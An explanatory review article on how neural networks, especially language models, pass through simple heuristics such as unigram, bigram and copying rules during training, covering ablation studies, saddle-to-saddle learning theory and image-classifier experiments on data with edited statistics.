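# How neural networks adopt and abandon simpler heuristics during training

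## What it means for a network to adopt and abandon a heuristic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these values until the function's outputs suit a task. Networks tend to pass through simpler rules before reaching their final method, and each rule improves the results for a while before a better one replaces it. Language models, for example, usually match the overall frequencies of words before they match the frequencies of word pairs. A heuristic is a simple rule of this kind, which is right often enough to lower the network's error even though a better rule exists.

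Researchers want to know what happens to a heuristic after a network's outputs stop following it, because a heuristic that remains in the network could affect the outputs again when the inputs change. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that a scientific account of its behaviour has to explain how that behaviour developed.

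### How training works

Much of the evidence concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully ...". Likely next words include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator".

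Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits: 0 bits if the model was certain of it, 1 bit if p was one half, 2 bits if p was one quarter. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over all N tokens of the training text,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. (Training software generally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

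Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a small distance downhill: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. The update depends only on the slope at the current parameters, so a rule that cuts the loss immediately can dominate the early updates even if the network will later need a different one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. In one version, distributional simplicity bias, networks first learn averages in the data, then how pairs of variables vary together, then more complex statistics.

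Researchers follow a network through training by saving checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters at particular steps. Many studies use the Pythia family of open language models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes the 154 checkpoints that come with each Pythia model: one from before training, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The checkpoints contain no direct record of a strategy that appears and disappears within one of these 1,000-step gaps.

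### Three predictors that disagree

The simplest heuristics in language modelling are n-gram predictors. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram predictor predicts each token from only the n−1 tokens before it. A unigram predictor therefore ignores the context, and a bigram predictor uses only the previous token.

Suppose a training corpus contains 100 words. The most common is "the", which occurs 8 times, while "her" occurs 6 times and "him" 4 times. The word "met" occurs 4 times, followed by "her" 3 times and by "him" once. After training on this corpus, a network processes a new text. The phrase "met Vale" has already appeared in the text, and the network has now reached "met" again.

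The unigram predictor gives its highest probability, 8/100, to "the". The bigram predictor gives its highest, 3/4, to "her". A third predictor finds the earlier "met" in the current text and copies the word that followed it, "Vale". This copying predictor is an in-context bigram, which makes the same kind of estimate as the bigram predictor but from counts in the current text instead of the corpus.

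If the next word is "her", its surprisal is 4.06 bits under the unigram predictor and 0.42 bits under the bigram predictor, so a network that moves from the first rule to the second lowers its loss. If the next word is "Vale", its estimated probability under the bigram predictor is zero and its surprisal is infinite, because the corpus contains no instance of "met Vale". (Practical n-gram predictors avoid this by falling back on counts of shorter runs, as Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) do in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* when they compare language models with n-grams.) Copying predicts "Vale" well because a name that has occurred once in a text is likely to occur there again, even if it is rare elsewhere.

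Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can copy in this way because of attention. An attention head is a component that, at each position in the text, assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how two heads combine to copy. The first, in an earlier layer, writes the identity of each token into the position after it, so that the position of "Vale" also holds the information that "met" came before. The second, called the induction head, uses this information at the later "met" to attend to "Vale" and raise its probability as the next token. A group of connected components that together carry out one computation is called a circuit. The copying circuit is more complicated in larger models, but the principle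 is the same.

Comparing first choices discards most of what a predictor outputs. The usual measure of distance between two complete sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it generally changes if they trade places. With the bigram predictor's probabilities after "met" as P and the unigram predictor's as Q, the sum is 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.06) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.04), or 3.39 bits. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used this measure to track how close four language models came to unigram and bigram predictions during training. They also relate it to the loss by noting that if P puts all its probability on the token that came next, the KL divergence is that token's surprisal.

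### Adoption and abandonment

A network has adopted a heuristic when its outputs match the heuristic's and change accordingly when someone changes the statistic the heuristic uses. Matching alone is weak evidence, because different heuristics make the same predictions on much ordinary text. If the earlier passage had read "met her", the bigram and copying predictors would both have predicted "her", and no one could have told from the output which rule the network was following.

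In Chang and Bergen's experiments, models approaching the unigram predictor also got closer to the bigram predictor. But the two predictors overlap, with an average KL divergence of 3.86 bits between them for models that use only preceding words. A model could therefore get to roughly that distance from the bigram predictor by learning word frequencies, without using the previous word. Better evidence for a bigram stage came later, when the models moved away from the unigram predictor but still got closer to the bigram predictor.

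Changing the statistic separates rules that matching leaves tangled. In the invented example, each change below alters the first choice of exactly one predictor.

| Change | Unigram | Bigram | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the | her | Vale |
| The earlier "met Vale" becomes "met Stone" | the | her | Stone |
| Retraining on a corpus where "him" follows "met" 3 times in 4 | the | him | Vale |
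| Retraining on a corpus where "of" is the commonest word | of | her | Vale |

Editing the current text is easy, but the other two edits require retraining the language model, because it stores what it has learned about the corpus in its parameters. Image classifiers are easier to test in this respect, since the relevant statistics, such as average colour, are in the image itself and a researcher can edit them directly.

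*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proposes two criteria for whether a network relies only on simple statistics. Giving examples of one class the simple statistics of another should make the network classify them as the other class, and removing all the more complex structure should not hurt its performance. For text, one can remove that structure by generating word sequences from a bigram model, which preserves the frequencies of word pairs but not longer patterns. A network that uses only word pairs should predict these sequences as well as it predicts real text.

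A network abandons a heuristic when its outputs later stop matching it. For example, the network predicts "Vale" where it used to predict "her", or its average KL divergence from the bigram predictor reaches a minimum and starts to rise. Abandonment can be partial. A network may depart from the bigram rule wherever a text contains a repeated name but still follow it everywhere else, so an average over many texts will show only a partial departure.

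### Why a change in outputs leaves the mechanism open

Both definitions concern outputs, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. In a transformer, this follows almost directly from the architecture, because each component adds to a running total that the final layer turns into a score, or logit, for every token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores.

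Suppose a network has a vocabulary of two words, "her" and "Vale". Early in training, a bigram component adds 3 to the score of "her" and nothing raises the score of "Vale", so "her" has a probability of about 95%. Later, "Vale" has a probability of about 95%. Several mechanisms could produce this change. The bigram component may have vanished while a copying head adds 3 to "Vale". The bigram component may still add 3 to "her" while the copying head adds 6 to "Vale". Or the bigram component may still add 3 to "her" while another component subtracts 3 from "her" and the copying head adds 3 to "Vale". In each case "Vale" leads by 3 points, so the probabilities are identical.

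Dahiya and Blondin traced a change in outputs to its causes in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their test sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models tended to give "John", the name that occurs twice. At step 2,000, the smallest model gave the right name in only 32% of cases, well below chance, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout this period. The researchers identified a set of attention heads that were copying the repeated name. When they changed the name in the information these heads took from the first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

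By the end of training, the same model strongly preferred "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin found that a different head had developed in the meantime, one that lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000 this head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John"; by step 3,000 it placed 85% there. They then transplanted the head's final parameters into the early models and left everything else, including the copying heads, unchanged. The transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final models in how strongly they favoured the right name. Much of the change in behaviour can therefore come from adding a head that counteracts the copying, without the unlearning that the outputs alone might suggest.

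It is less clear how much copying the finished models still do. In the smallest one, scrambling the internal state at the first "John" helps the right answer about as much at the end of training as it did at step 2,000. That is consistent with continued copying, but scrambling destroys everything stored at that position, so something other than copying could be the cause. The old error does not return when the researchers neutralise the suppressing head. The three models still choose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases, which means that other components also support the right answer.

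### Four possible fates

A superseded heuristic can have one of four outcomes, which differ in what remains of it inside the network and whether that remainder still affects the network's behaviour. Researchers distinguish these outcomes mainly by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and observing what changes. They can also test the network under distribution shift, using inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

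| Fate | The bigram rule in the "met" example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | No part of the network derives "her" from "met" any longer | The rule returns on no inputs, and ablating the components that once carried it changes nothing |
| Built upon | The copying circuit uses the old component's output as one of its inputs | Ablating the old component breaks the copying too |
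| Suppressed on familiar inputs only | The old component still favours "her", and something cancels it on text like the training data | "Her" returns on unfamiliar text, or when a researcher ablates whatever cancels it |
| Still contributing | The network adds the bigram score to the copying score | Ablating the old component shifts the probabilities on ordinary text, while the copying survives |

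Erasure is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a claim that something is absent. A position paper on the term "machine unlearning", also titled *Position* (2026), argues that output tests alone cannot show whether an attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a language model has succeeded. In a small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training had silenced one output, but useful information about it could survive just below the threshold at which the output unit becomes active. Restoring a single parameter to its earlier value partly exposed that information.

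Ablation can also mislead researchers. Barez and colleagues note that networks often have several redundant pathways for one behaviour, so removing one may have little effect. They also report that the components responsible for an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists. If one head carried the bigram rule at step 1,000, ablating that head at step 100,000 may have no effect because another head now carries the rule. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal states, can lead to the opposite mistake. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

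Ablating a component of an earlier heuristic in the finished network can show that the new strategy depends on that component now, but not that the strategy needed it to develop. Testing that requires an intervention during training. Barez and colleagues describe one from earlier work on induction heads, in which researchers changed the architecture so that the copying circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never acquired, and deeper models gained it sooner. A similar test for a heuristic would block or delay it and check whether its successor also failed to appear or appeared later.

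Suppression of an old rule is best tested on inputs where the old and new rules disagree and to which the network has had no chance to adapt. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a possible example. Some small networks judged unfamiliar bracket sequences by their first symbol alone, though they could not have been applying that rule to familiar ones. The paper attributes this to a vestigial circuit left over from early training.

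Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can reduce a behaviour while leaving its mechanism in use. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined language models fine-tuned to stop following misleading cues in their prompts. The models still made some errors by following cues, mostly cues that the fine-tuning had not included. Replacing the internal activity of the heads that carried the cue corrected between 60% and 91% of these remaining errors, whereas doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

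A heuristic is easy to overlook when it still affects a network's outputs but doesn't change its top prediction. Michaelov and colleagues test for this kind of influence by checking whether a word's overall frequency helps predict the probability a language model gives it, after accounting for how often the word follows the four words before it. If frequency does help, the model's outputs still lean towards common words, though the test does not show which part of the network is responsible.

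*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a largely theoretical paper, replaces the four fates with three categories: circuits that survive to the end of training, circuits that an abrupt reorganisation destroys, and circuits that are lost to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks parameters that do not help to lower the loss. This scheme separates two causes of erasure, but it groups circuits that the network uses constantly with circuits that it suppresses on every familiar input. The four fates can also occur together. For example, a single bigram component could feed the copying circuit, add a little to the score of "her" on ordinary text, and take over the prediction when a text contains nothing to copy.

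## Theory: why gradient descent learns in stages

A network trained by gradient descent often learns one part of its solution, makes little progress for a while, and then learns another, instead of improving every part at the same rate. For some very simple networks, researchers can derive mathematically both this behaviour and whether the network keeps the part it learned first.

### A network simple enough to solve

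Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a two-layer network with no nonlinearity between the layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could represent the same function, but training is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights from the two layers.

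Suppose such a network receives either "penguin" or "robin" as its input and has to produce these scores:

| | Flying | Feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0 | 2 |
| Robin | 2 | 3 |

A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into two simpler tables called modes. In each mode, every bird and every property has a weight, and each score is proportional to the product of the two weights. The mode's strength, s, measures how much of the original table it accounts for.

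The strong mode (s = 4) gives the penguin 0.8 for flying and 1.6 for feathers, and the robin exactly twice as much of each. This is a crude rule that birds fly and have feathers, with higher values for robins. The weak mode (s = 1) corrects it by adding −0.8 for flying and 0.4 for feathers to the penguin, and 0.4 and −0.2 to the robin.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. They also assume that the initial weights already line up with the modes, so that the modes do not interfere with one another. Each mode then has just two numbers to learn: a, its weight into the hidden layer, and b, its weight out of it. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

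τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are tiny, neither grows quickly. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Integrating this from the starting value u₀ gives the time at which the product reaches any value u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

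The network has learned half of a mode when u = s/2, which happens at time (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. If both modes start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong one is half learned at 1.04τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. The table follows both modes through training.

| Time | Strong mode (final value 4) | Weak mode (final value 1) | Total squared error | Penguin's flying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.0 | 0.00 |
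| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.01 | 6.2 | 0.34 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 6τ | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error drops steeply, barely changes between 1.5τ and 2τ, and then drops again. This happens because the network has two layers. With a single layer, each mode's weight w would follow τ dw/dt = s − w, and both modes would be halfway to their final values at 0.69τ, whatever their strengths.

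The formula was also reasonably accurate when its assumptions didn't hold. Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 items whose features followed a tree of categories, and the learning curves were close to the predicted ones. A nonlinear network's curves on the same task were also close, though the researchers caution that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

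### Why training stalls and then resumes

At 2τ the example network is close to a point where the strong mode is complete and the weak mode is absent. At that exact point, a and b are both zero for the weak mode, so neither can grow, and the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Increasing a and b together would still lower the loss, so the point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. It is shaped like a mountain pass, where the ground is level in the middle, rises on two sides and falls on the other two. In this type of network, every point of zero slope is either a best solution or a saddle.

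Training escapes the saddle because the weak mode is never exactly zero. While it is small, it grows exponentially, roughly as u₀e^(2st/τ), but it must grow several hundredfold before it noticeably affects the loss, which takes longer from a smaller starting value. Lowering u₀ from one thousandth to one millionth moves the halfway times to 1.90τ and 6.91τ and roughly doubles the gap between them, from 2.4τ to 5.0τ. The weak mode's climb from 10% to 90% of its final value takes 2.2τ in both cases, so smaller initial weights turn overlapping learning curves into separate steps.

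*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a general version of this result. Near each saddle, the network's predictions barely change for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size of the weights. The network then moves to the next saddle in a time that does not grow as the initial weights shrink. Between moves, its predictions contain only the modes above a certain strength. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

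### Stalling in other architectures

Linear networks differ greatly from the networks people use. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. It measures simplicity by the number of effective units, which are the neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads the architecture would need to produce the network's current outputs.

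For all these architectures, they prove that a wide network can stall wherever a narrower one can. If a network with one attention head has reached a point of zero slope, adding a second head with all its weights at zero leaves the outputs unchanged and the slope at zero. A network with many heads can therefore stop at the best solution for one head. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the extra heads could lower the loss further.

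They also prove that an effectively narrow network can stay that way. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical and act as a single neuron. Along some paths from one saddle to the next, the network stays effectively narrow and gains one effective unit at a time.

Neither proof shows that training follows such a path. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does in two-layer networks with small initial weights, though their argument is partly heuristic. In linear networks, the data determine the order of the stages, because strong modes grow faster than weak ones. In simplified attention without the usual normalising step, the order depends instead on the initial weights, through a rich-get-richer effect.

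A simple equation of this kind is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the two mechanisms produce different behavior. When all modes had the same strength, a linear network learned them together, while simplified attention still learned in stages. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the initial values closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

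The theory also identifies exceptions. Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, start out much like linear networks, but nothing then keeps them effectively narrow, so they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

### Targets with and without early steps

How long a network stalls also depends on whether the task offers partial solutions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider inputs made up of d independent values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct output depends on only a few of these values, and the network has to find out which ones. They compare two targets:

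- a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the last step on its own, z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase and the isolated product use the same four variables. On the staircase, learning z₁ alone lowers the mean squared error from 4 to 3, adding z₁z₂ lowers it to 2, and so on. On the isolated product, a network that uses only three of the variables does no better than one that always outputs zero, because the missing variable is equally likely to flip the product's sign or leave it unchanged.

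Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called leap complexity. For each ordering of the target's terms, they find the largest number of new variables that any single term introduces. The leap complexity is the smallest such number across all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the isolated product.

They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random samples of the data, needs about d steps for a leap of 1 and about d^(k−1) steps for a larger leap k, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes a fresh example at every step. With d = 100, and ignoring constants, the staircase would take about a hundred steps and the isolated product about a million.

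Gradient descent learns the staircase faster than the isolated product because the initial slope is larger. At the start of training, the signal towards z₁ in the staircase does not shrink as d grows, while the signal towards the four variables of the isolated product is of order d^(−3/2), or one thousandth when d = 100. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the isolated product would reduce the estimated number of training steps from d³ to d. A partial rule can therefore make a later one much easier to find, although in this example adding the partial rule changes the task itself.

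When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a complete three-term staircase, it quickly found the right variables without visibly stalling. Long plateaus appeared when steps were missing from the staircase. On a target whose terms used 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, with d = 100, a network learned the first term in roughly d training steps, while the later terms took on the order of d³, d³ and d⁴.

The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time with bounded weights. The target must be a series of nested products, each introducing at least two new variables (or one variable at a higher power). Experiments with ordinary training, including some on five-layer networks, are consistent with the conjecture.

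### N-gram predictors as near-stationary points

For text, n-gram predictors are partial solutions. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) ask why a transformer would stall at one of these. Every training sequence in their task comes from a different, randomly drawn n-gram source, so corpus statistics don't help and the network has to estimate probabilities from counts within the current sequence. An in-context k-gram predictor does this by conditioning on only the last k−1 tokens, so if k is smaller than n, it ignores some of the useful context.

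Suppose the data comes from a trigram model in which "C" follows "A B" 90% of the time and "D B" 10% of the time. If the two contexts are equally common, the best bigram prediction for "C" after "B" is 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low after "A B" and too high after "D B". Raising the prediction slightly in both contexts helps in one as much as it hurts in the other. Only a change that treats the contexts differently would lower the loss.

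Varre and colleagues construct transformers in which the head that could fetch the earlier token outputs zero and the next layer gives no weight to that head's output. Changing either one alone has no effect. The linear network had the same obstacle when a and b were both zero, because neither could grow without the other.

Varre and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope is zero if the network's probabilities are correct given the recent tokens it uses, and if the effect of any small parameter change depends only on those tokens and on the source of the sequence. They then prove that their k-gram transformers approach this condition as the sequences become infinitely long and the attention parameters infinitely large, so they call these configurations near-stationary.

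The proof uses a simplified transformer with two attention layers and some fixed weights. It does not show that training reaches these configurations, how training leaves them, or why they occur in a particular order. Under certain assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary, so the theorem does not explain why a network would use the previous token first.

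Varre and colleagues trained this kind of transformer on trigram sources with five symbols, using sequences of 32 tokens. The two heads in its first layer initially spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the network behaved like a bigram predictor. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the network became a trigram predictor.

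*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how a transformer escapes. It studies a one-layer transformer trained on a single source with fixed statistics. Each new token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random according to the overall token frequencies, and one token is more common than any other. When the initial weights are small, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the output weights grow first, while the attention parameters hardly change.

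The network then approaches a point where it acts as a unigram predictor. Chen and colleagues prove that the slope is zero there and that small attention parameters grow exponentially away from it, so the point is a saddle. They observed in experiments that training comes close to this point, but did not prove that it does. The theory also assumes unlimited data and very long sequences.

### What happens to the earlier solution

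Training doesn't remove anything the linear network has already learned. The strong mode reaches 4.00 by 2τ and stays there. The penguin's flying score rises to 0.77 and then falls back to zero because, by the end of training, the weak mode subtracts the 0.8 that the strong mode adds. That score alone would suggest that the network had adopted the rule that birds fly and later abandoned it for penguins, but removing the weak mode would bring the old error back.

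*Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, lists "semantic illusions" among the effects that deep linear networks reproduce. These are false associations that appear during learning and later go away. The superseded heuristic here is the strong mode, and it still contributes, which is one of the four possible fates of such a heuristic. Learning in stages therefore does not imply that a network discards anything.

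Leap complexity also gives no reason to expect a network to lose what it learned early, because each early term is part of the final target. In the trigram experiment, the network kept only part of its early mechanism. Both heads attended to the previous token during the bigram plateau. By the end, one still did, as a trigram predictor requires, while the network had put the other to a new use. The results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with such changes because they concern the number of effective units, and an existing unit's weights may change when another is added.

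Other models do predict that part of an earlier solution goes away. The clearest is by Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. In these networks each input has its own pair of weights, whose product is the input's effective weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the inputs. Unlike in the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, the inputs can be correlated. One example has two inputs, A and B:

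| Stage | Effective weight of A | Effective weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first jump | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the second jump | 0 | 1.6 |
| Final solution | −0.2 | 2 |

Before the network uses input B, the best weight for input A is positive because A serves as a proxy for B. Once the network uses B, the proxy is no longer useful, and A's weight in the full solution is negative. The weight cannot go directly from positive to negative. It first drops to zero, and training stalls at another saddle before the weight becomes negative.

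This is erasure in the strict sense, since A has no influence for a time. Pesme and Flammarion prove the whole sequence, including the times of the jumps, for regression on nearly any data, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. The simplest linear theory assumes uncorrelated inputs, which rules out stand-ins like A, and this is one reason it shows only accumulation.

In the transformer that Chen and colleagues analyse, an attention pattern weakens after it has formed. Once the network leaves the unigram saddle, its attention concentrates on the most common token. This moves that token's embedding in one direction and the other tokens' embeddings in the opposite direction, which gradually weakens the concentration. Small differences among the rarer tokens then allow a new cycle to begin. Chen and colleagues also observed these cycles when training on Wikipedia text and simple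 stories. Information about token frequencies can remain in the embeddings and output weights after the attention pattern fades.

Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, describe a slower way for networks to lose a feature they have learned, which Montanari and Urbani had identified in 2025. The correct output depends on a single direction in the input, which a very wide two-layer network has to find. The neurons quickly align with this direction while the size of the output weights hardly changes. Under certain conditions, the alignment then declines towards zero while the output weights grow without limit, and the loss keeps falling throughout.

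This is possible because the linear part of the network's output is proportional to aR, and the curved parts to aR², aR³ and so on. Lowering R while raising a to hold aR fixed keeps the linear part and shrinks the curved parts. This lowers the loss if the target lacks the curvature that the neurons produce, or has it with the opposite sign. In the limit only the linear part remains, so the network ends up with a simpler function than the one it was learning.

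The decline is very gradual. Depending on the form of the curvature, halving R may take an 8-fold or 16-fold increase in total training time. Larger initial output weights make the loss of alignment less likely. The theorem depends on a separation between fast and slow changes that Imai and colleagues take from numerical simulations. They also saw a similar decline in trained networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons.

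The training method can also affect which features a network emphasises at each stage. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Under this method, the network can first amplify minor features and later shift to major ones. The paper reports that ordinary gradient descent does not produce this shift. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, new features become active, but the same feature can remain dominant throughout.

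### How far the theory reaches

Most of these results require small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random weights shorten the plateaus because training doesn't pass as close to the saddles. At intermediate sizes, networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but the stages were less distinct. Large random weights generally remove saddle-to-saddle dynamics. But a linear network can still stall between stages if its large initial weights have a simple structure, equivalent to that of a narrower network.

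Depth makes the mathematics harder. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the region around zero weights becomes so flat in deep networks that the loss's second derivatives may not show which direction leads out of it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It proves that the best direction out of this region favours simple weight matrices in the deeper layers. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that the network then visits a series of saddles.

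The noise from training on small batches seems to be less of a problem. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) included it in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* and found that it did not fundamentally change the sequence of stages. Their derivation assumes specially aligned weights, but experiments without that assumption gave qualitatively similar results.

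Idealised data may make the stages look more distinct than they would in practice. In the linear formula, modes of strength 4 and 3.5 reach their halfway points at 1.04τ and 1.17τ, too close together to leave a plateau. A dataset with many modes of similar strength could therefore produce a smooth loss curve even though the network learns the modes in order of strength.

A sudden drop in the loss can also come from gradual changes in many parts of the network. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. They think saddle-to-saddle dynamics may be linked to the specialisation of attention heads, but say the link is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

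## Image classifiers tested on data with edited statistics

Researchers can test whether image classifiers learn real data in stages by editing the images' statistics. The earlier approach was to compare a network's answers on unedited photographs with those of a much simpler classifier.

### How much a linear classifier explains

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early success such a classifier could explain. Comparing accuracy alone would not show this, because two classifiers can both be right 75% of the time and make different mistakes.

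Let Y be the correct label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is the number of bits that F reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference,

μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

Suppose two classes are equally common and both classifiers are right 75% of the time. If they always agree, F provides 0.19 bits of information about the label, all of which L also provides, so the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. If their mistakes are independent, F provides 0.14 bits beyond what L provides, so the linear classifier explains about 24% of the network's performance.

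Kalimeris and colleagues used three tasks with two classes each. One was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST. The other two divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, into two groups, for example animals and vehicles. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 79% of the network's performance on MNIST, and 80% and 74% on the two CIFAR-10 tasks. An equally good classifier with random errors would have explained 52%, 31% and 2%. The 52% for MNIST is high because two accurate classifiers agree on most images.

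These results describe the network's predictions on ordinary inputs, not its internal computation. In one small example, a network agreed closely with a linear classifier on data like its training set, but its decision boundary was very far from linear elsewhere.

After the first phase, μ stayed near its maximum, I(L;Y), even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. Kalimeris and colleagues describe this as the network retaining the linear classifier. However, a network that labelled every test image correctly would also reach that maximum, whatever method it used. The result therefore shows that the network continued to do well on images that the linear rule got right, but it does not show that the network was still computing that rule.

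They also looked for later stages by comparing an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. The part of the 18-layer network's performance that each smaller network explained grew at first and then levelled off, earliest for the 2-layer network. The stages were less distinct for the 4-layer and 6-layer networks, perhaps because the number of layers is only a rough measure of simplicity.

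### Training on synthetic copies of the data

A linear classifier's weights can still depend on complicated properties of the data. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) therefore examined which image statistics affect learning at each stage. The simplest are the mean value of each pixel and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe patterns across three or more pixels.

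The experiments used several synthetic copies of CIFAR-10. One contained random images drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to each class, which preserves the class's means and covariances but no other structure. No distribution can have third-order structure without also having higher-order structure, so the closer copies were made with image generators. One set came from generative adversarial networks trained on each class, and a more realistic set, cifar5m, came from a diffusion model.

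They then trained a ResNet-18 from the same initial weights on each copy and on the real images, and tested each trained network on real photographs.

| Training images | Statistics in common with CIFAR-10 | Steps during which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Means and covariances of each class | About 50 |
| Adversarial network samples | Also some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
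| cifar5m | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 training steps, a network trained only on Gaussian noise with the same means and covariances as photographs classified photographs as accurately as one trained on the photographs themselves. Those statistics were therefore enough to reach normal accuracy at that stage, but the two networks may have learned different rules.

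The networks trained on the two more realistic copies kept performing similarly long after the network trained on the Gaussian copy had fallen behind. These longer matches are harder to interpret because the two copies probably differ in their third-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that point in training.

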